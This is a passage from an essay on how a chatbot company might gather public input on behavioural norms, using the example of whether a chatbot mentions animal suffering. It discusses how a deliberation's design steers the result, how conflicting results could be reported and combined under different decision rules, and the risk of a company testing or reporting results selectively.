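The philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that justice requires rules that people can verify. If a husband says his back hurts too much to wash up, his wife can't measure his pain to tell whether he is doing his fair share. Cohen thought fairness still requires the couple to make an effort in good faith. This is plausible for a couple who trust each other. But critics of steering doubt the organisers' good faith, or think nobody should have to rely on it, so a company has more reason than a husband to follow a rule that outsiders can check.

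Publication also lets a company justify its design. Rawls held that people who exercise political power should offer reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A company may be able to give such a reason for including someone to speak for animals, because they are affected, or for leaving that person out, because it had two days and could not hear from everyone affected. When both designs are reasonable but produce different verdicts, showing that the chosen design was reasonable does not explain why it should prevail over the other.

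An appeal to consent has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes how social contract theorists moved from asking what people had agreed to towards asking what they would agree to if rational. Rational users might agree to either briefing, so their hypothetical consent gives no reason to choose one over the other.

People can at least contest a choice once they know about it. If the verdict is sensitive, they can use the figures to see which choice to attack, and if it is robust, they can propose a design that nobody has tried. But they also need an opportunity to change the decision. If the company publishes the figures after it has trained the model, critics can influence only the next round. It could instead publish them before training, take objections for two months and answer each one in writing. An explanation given after the vote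 can then still partly serve the purpose of one given before it.

### Conditional results

A company can also avoid claiming more than its evidence supports. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that scientific advisers should stop reducing their disagreements to a single answer. He wants advice to be plural, setting out several reasonable interpretations, and conditional, stating the assumptions and values behind each.

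His main example is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies, so a politician who saw only one study could call almost any policy "science-based". A company that runs a single assembly is in a similar position, because it sees one precise result and not the others it might have obtained.

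In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), Stirling applies the argument to public engagement. He thinks that highly designed processes can close down a debate by pushing people towards a verdict, and that they should instead map the alternatives and the political implications of each. He argues that expertise cannot settle some questions, such as the relative importance of humans and animals, or of present and future generations.

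A conditional report on a norm about animals might read, with invented figures: "After hearing a witness for animals, 57% of participants supported the norm. Without the witness, 41% did." Both sentences can be true, and neither presents the result as the will of the public. The steering objection is about verdicts that claim public authority, so it does not apply to either sentence. If the figures had been 57% and 56%, the company could have reported that a majority supported the norm with or without the witness.

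However, readers may forget the condition. A journalist, or the company's own marketing department, could shorten the report to "most people want chatbots to speak up for animals". The company can make this harder by always giving the two figures together.

### From conditional advice to a single norm

Conditional reporting works by giving up the claim that the public decided. Stirling accepts this and expects decisions to become more openly political once officials can no longer hide behind a single scientific answer. He offers the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee as a model. Its members make their differing recommendations and reasons public, and the committee still sets one interest rate.

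Parliament gave the committee the power to set the rate, so the committee's decision is binding even when its members disagree. A company that publishes four conflicting results has no such authority. It can say only that it made the decision itself after considering them.

Some decision-makers may resist advice in this form. In 1999 Stirling and his colleagues mapped how leading advisers' rankings of genetically modified crops and their alternatives changed under different assumptions. Civil servants told him that results like these would be "absolutely no use" in policy-making, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This is one anecdote from an advocate of the method, but it suggests that officials may underestimate what a minister can use.

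A 2003 UK scientific review of genetically modified crops reported uncertainties and disagreements instead of a single conclusion, but this openness did not prevent political pressure. The committee's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage the career of Stirling, who was a member. He concludes that plural and conditional advice makes manipulation easier to see but does not stop it.

*“Opening Up” and “Closing Down”* (Stirling, 2008) distinguishes appraisal, in which people assess the options, from commitment, in which someone chooses one. A company can report any number of conditional results during appraisal. But when a user asks how to choose a leg of lamb, the company's chatbot either mentions animal suffering or it doesn't. Unless the verdict is robust, meaning that every result supports the same choice, the company has to go against at least one of its own results.

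A company can sometimes reduce the conflict. It could look for a weaker norm that passes under every design, such as mentioning suffering only to users who ask about ethics or farming methods. It would need to put this norm to participants, because support for it does not follow from the earlier votes. It could also let users decide whether the chatbot mentions suffering. But it would still have to choose a default, and people tend to keep defaults even when they know about them.

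### Whether disclosure undoes an influence

Critics argue that a reader cannot undo the organisers' choice, because the participants have already voted under whichever briefing they received. A reader who learns that a witness raised support by 16 points still can't find out how they would have voted if they had taken part.

The closest evidence comes from research on nudges, which influence choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or changing people's incentives much. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, people who know about an influence can largely resist it.

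In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) tested whether telling people about defaults stops the defaults from influencing them. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance medical directive, a form stating what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say, with some options already selected. The researchers told them about these defaults either beforehand or afterwards, and then let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced what people chose.

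*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed a nudge more often when the researchers disclosed it. Disclosure had no detectable effect on outcomes such as how people perceived the nudge or whoever was responsible for it.

This evidence is narrow, since defaults accounted for 88% of the results and only two publications reported field studies. Most of the experiments also had no group without a nudge, so researchers could not separate the nudge's effect from that of the disclosure message, which might have encouraged the behaviour by itself. When Bruns and colleagues analysed only the studies with such a group, they found no significant effect of disclosure in either direction.

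People may also respond to whether disclosure is voluntary. *Transparent by choice*, which reports two experiments with 364 people, found that participants distinguished voluntary disclosure from disclosure required by regulation, and that voluntary disclosure made them more likely to accept a default. By analogy, a company that volunteers its sensitivity figures may seem so honest that people accept its verdict without examining the figures. Disclosure would then make people less likely to challenge the company's choice, even though it was meant to help them do so.

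Unlike a default, however, a witness gives participants reasons that they can discuss. Organisers could test disclosure on the participants themselves by holding a first vote, showing half of the juries the briefing that other juries had received, and then letting every jury vote again. If support converged between juries that had started with different briefings but had now seen both, disclosure would have undone part of the effect of the original choice of briefing. The organisers should not reveal how the other juries voted, because that could influence people by itself.

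### Whether disclosure changes trust

In 2021 Finland's environment ministry commissioned university researchers to run a citizens' jury of 33 people on climate policy. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, used it to test what makes outsiders trust a jury. They randomly assigned 2,992 people to 16 descriptions of it, which varied in four ways:

- whether they mentioned the university researchers or only the ministry
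- whether they explained that the jurors represented the population by age, gender, education and place of living
- whether they mentioned balanced information and questions to experts
- whether they included an excerpt from the jury's recommendations

Only the excerpt affected overall trust, raising the average by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. In Himmelroos and colleagues' analysis, all the differences between the 16 descriptions together explain only about 1% of the variation in trust. They call the excerpt's effect "very large" and say it accounts for over half of the variation, but they probably mean over half of that 1%.

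The description of who the jurors were had a narrower effect. It made people somewhat more likely to think the jury could represent diverse views and would influence political decisions.

The jury had criticised some of the ministry's proposals, but the researchers chose an excerpt about one the jury supported, which was to make climate-friendly food cheaper. The excerpt favoured incentives over higher prices, which may have reassured people who feared costly climate measures. Another excerpt might have raised trust less, or lowered it.

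The experiment gives a company little reason to expect that describing its procedure will win much trust. It also gives little reason to fear that a description will destroy trust, but participants read only about standard features that made the jury look good. They were not told that a different briefing would have reversed the recommendation. Himmelroos and colleagues cite a less reassuring study, Már and Gastil (2023), which found that people saw a panel as less legitimate when they learned that it had heard advocates for and against a proposal.

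Researchers could test sensitivity reports directly by showing everyone the same verdict, then telling one group nothing about other designs, a second group that the verdict held under them, and a third that it changed. If answers varied as much as they did in Finland, researchers would need about 550 people per group to detect a difference of a third of a point.

Good disclosure would widen the gap in trust between robust verdicts and sensitive ones, which deserve less trust. Higher trust would be the wrong measure of success, because a polished report might make people trust a verdict that the organisers had steered.

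A company may also find that testing several designs makes its decision less acceptable. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland to judge fictitious political decisions that always went against their preferences. People found a decision fairer and were more willing to accept it if a citizens' assembly had considered the issue, but largely only when the decision followed the assembly's recommendation. If four assemblies disagree, the company has to go against at least one, and people who dislike the outcome can cite an assembly that took their side. This gives an organiser a reason to run only one assembly.

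### Four designs and one norm

A company that does test still needs a decision rule, which turns several results into one decision. Consider again the norm that a chatbot should mention animal suffering when a user asks for advice on buying meat. The company will accept a norm if more than 50% support it. It tries four designs, with and without an animal-welfare witness and with and without seed statements about animals. The figures are invented, and they are exact, so sampling error plays no part:

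| | Animal seed statements | No animal seed statements |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare witness | 62% | 57% |
| No witness | 54% | 41% |

The witness adds 16 points without the seed statements but 8 with them, and the seed statements add 13 points without the witness but 5 with one. Their effects overlap, perhaps because both remind participants that the norm concerns animals. A conditional report could be that a majority supported the norm whenever the organisers raised the interests of animals, and a minority did when the organisers left participants to raise them.

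The report is accurate, but it does not tell the company what to do. That depends on the rule:

| Decision rule | Relevant figure | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Every design must pass | 41% (lowest) | Rejected |
| At least one design must pass | 62% (highest) | Accepted |
| A majority of designs must pass | Three of four | Accepted |
| The average must pass | 53.5% | Accepted |
| A design fixed in advance must pass | 41% with neither addition, 54% to 62% with one or both | Rejected or accepted |

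Someone who wants to protect users from norms with doubtful support can defend the first rule. The second is hard to defend, because a company that tried enough designs could get almost anything accepted. Counting the designs under which a norm passes treats a narrow pass the same as a comfortable one, and averaging the results avoids this. Fixing a design in advance prevents the company from choosing one after it sees the results, but the verdict then depends on that one design.

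The average also depends on how much weight each design gets. Equal weights give 53.5%. Someone who thinks people ordinarily form opinions about chatbots without any mention of animals might give half the weight to the design with neither addition and divide the rest equally among the others. This lowers the average to 49.3%, and the norm fails.

Stirling mentions another rule, minimising regret, under which the company chooses the decision that would be less bad if mistaken. If it accepts the norm and true support is 41%, opponents outnumber supporters by 18 points. If it rejects the norm and true support is 62%, supporters outnumber opponents by 24 points. Rejection risks the larger mistake, so the company should accept the norm. But this treats both mistakes as equally serious and counts only people. If the company thought an unwanted lecture was one and a half times as bad as an unwanted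 silence, the 18 points would become 27, which is more than 24, and it should reject the norm. If it also counted harm to animals, the case for accepting would be stronger.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss a similar choice in the Habermas Machine between counting everyone's preferences equally and considering only the most dissatisfied person, an approach they associate with Rawls. They call the counting rule a "transparent lever" for controlling how much weight different perspectives get. People can still disagree about which rule to use, even when they can see which one is being used.

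Requiring every design to pass resembles the Rawlsian approach, since both depend only on the worst case. But the most dissatisfied person may have a complaint that deserves special protection, whereas a design has no interests to protect. This requirement therefore needs another defence, such as the importance of avoiding norms that people might not want.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the rule matches the claim the company wants to make. If it wants to say that the public accepts a norm under any of the four designs, every design has to pass. If it wants to describe support under a typical design, the average is appropriate. If it wants to report what people think after hearing from an animal-welfare witness, it should choose a design with the witness. In this example, the company can truthfully make the second and third claims but not the first. It still has to decide how strong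 a claim it needs before it trains the model, and so it still has to choose a rule for acting.

If the verdict were robust, the choice of rule would hardly matter. For example, if the four figures were 62%, 60%, 59% and 57%, the norm would pass under every rule in the table.

### Who may choose the rule

The company should not choose the rule after seeing the figures, because it could then pick the one that gives the verdict it wants. Choosing beforehand is better, but a company can often predict which rule will give that verdict. For example, if it does not want to change its chatbot, it can require a change to pass under every design.

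The participants could choose, but those who heard the witness might prefer a different rule from those who didn't. A legislature or regulator would have more authority to bind users. But politicians have their own interest in what chatbots say about farming or about politicians, and a company serving many countries would face many legislatures.

Alternatively, a second assembly could choose one rule for all the norms under consideration before anyone knows the results. Its members would find it hard to favour a particular verdict, because a rule that helped one norm they liked might defeat another. Critics could still ask who designed the second assembly, which leads to the same regress as asking who chooses the designs. The organisers could run the second assembly under several designs too. If large majorities preferred the average under every briefing on decision rules, the rule would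 be robust even though support for the norm was not, and it could settle what to do about that norm.

The organisers might instead ask the second assembly which of the four designs was fairest. To judge whether leaving out the witness was reasonable, its members would have to learn what the witness says, so they could no longer consider the norm as people who had never heard the argument. This does not disqualify them, since anyone judging the omission would need to know something about what was left out, but they may be more inclined to include the witness than the original participants would have been.

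It is also unclear whether the public would accept a second assembly overriding the first. In an Irish experiment, Germann and colleagues found that it made no difference whether elected representatives or referendum voters rejected an assembly's recommendation, but they did not test one assembly overruling another. And no second assembly can include animals, so humans alone would still choose between designs with and without a witness for them.

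### Why current practice is not neutral

A company that leaves its chatbot as it is when results conflict may still be taking a side. The opposite norm is that the chatbot should not mention animal suffering unless the user asks. If everyone who did not support the original norm supports this one, its support under the four designs is 38%, 43%, 46% and 59%, so both norms fail when every design must pass.

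The outcome then depends on each developer's current practice. Given identical votes, a chatbot that now says nothing about animals would stay silent, while a rival's chatbot that already mentions their suffering would continue to do so. The two chatbots would do opposite things because their developers started with different practices, even though the participants gave the same answers.

Somebody also chose the current practice or let it develop during training. The people it affects may never have authorised it or heard it justified. A company that had to show majority support for its existing norms under all four designs might have to give up many of them. A company could also change its practice shortly before an assembly and then defend the new practice as the status quo.

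Stirling lists several questions that regulators can ask about a technology, including what would be best, what would be safest and what would be tolerable. He observes that they routinely ask whether the technology is worse than what people have now, which is a reasonable question, but one that someone has chosen over the others.

There are still good reasons to avoid needless change. Users may rely on how a chatbot behaves, retraining costs money, and a new norm may have unforeseen effects. A company that keeps its current practice for such reasons should state them, and should not present the conflicting votes as support for the practice. It could also set a date for reconsidering the norm, since the choice of fallback matters less when the decision is temporary.

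Governments often reject or change an assembly's recommendations. Germann and colleagues cite figures showing that the French government rejected 53% of the recommendations from the Citizens' Convention for Climate and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. A company that publishes sensitivity results could use them as a respectable reason to do the same, so it should say beforehand how much disagreement between designs would lead it to set a recommendation aside.

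### Selective testing and reporting

A company that wants the norm on animal suffering could leave out the design with neither addition and announce that a majority supported the norm under all three designs. A company that opposes the norm could report only the two designs without the witness, which average 47.5%. The first could defend its selection by saying that a process that never mentions animals is defective, and the second by calling a witness for animals a form of advocacy.

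Tessler and colleagues warn that trying to improve a deliberation can become "cooking the books" if it unfairly silences minority views or replaces people's own judgement. A company can do something similar when it decides which designs count as improvements. Publishing a list of designs in advance would reveal which ones a company left out.

Steering is harder to notice when someone tests only the verdicts they dislike. Suppose a company has 20 verdicts from a public-input process and likes ten of them. Four of the ten it likes and four of the ten it dislikes would change under another reasonable design. If the company tests only the ten it dislikes and discards those that change, it keeps all ten of the verdicts it likes and six of the others. If it tested all 20, it would keep six of each. Every sensitivity report the company published would be accurate, but the final list would still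 favour the verdicts it likes.

Critics can also be selective about which results they want tested. A livestock association might demand that a norm on animal suffering be tested under four designs but accept a single survey that favours silence, and animal advocates might do the reverse. Disliking a result doesn't make it wrong to demand a test, and people with a stake in a verdict often notice real faults. But the side that can afford more tests will find more faults in the verdicts it opposes.

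Organisers can reduce this bias by testing every verdict or, if that costs too much, a random sample drawn before anyone sees the results. Critics could request further tests if the organisers also tested as many verdicts that those critics had not challenged. The same rules should apply to the norms that the company's employees wrote. Otherwise a company could discard the public's norms for being sensitive to design and replace them with its own untested ones.
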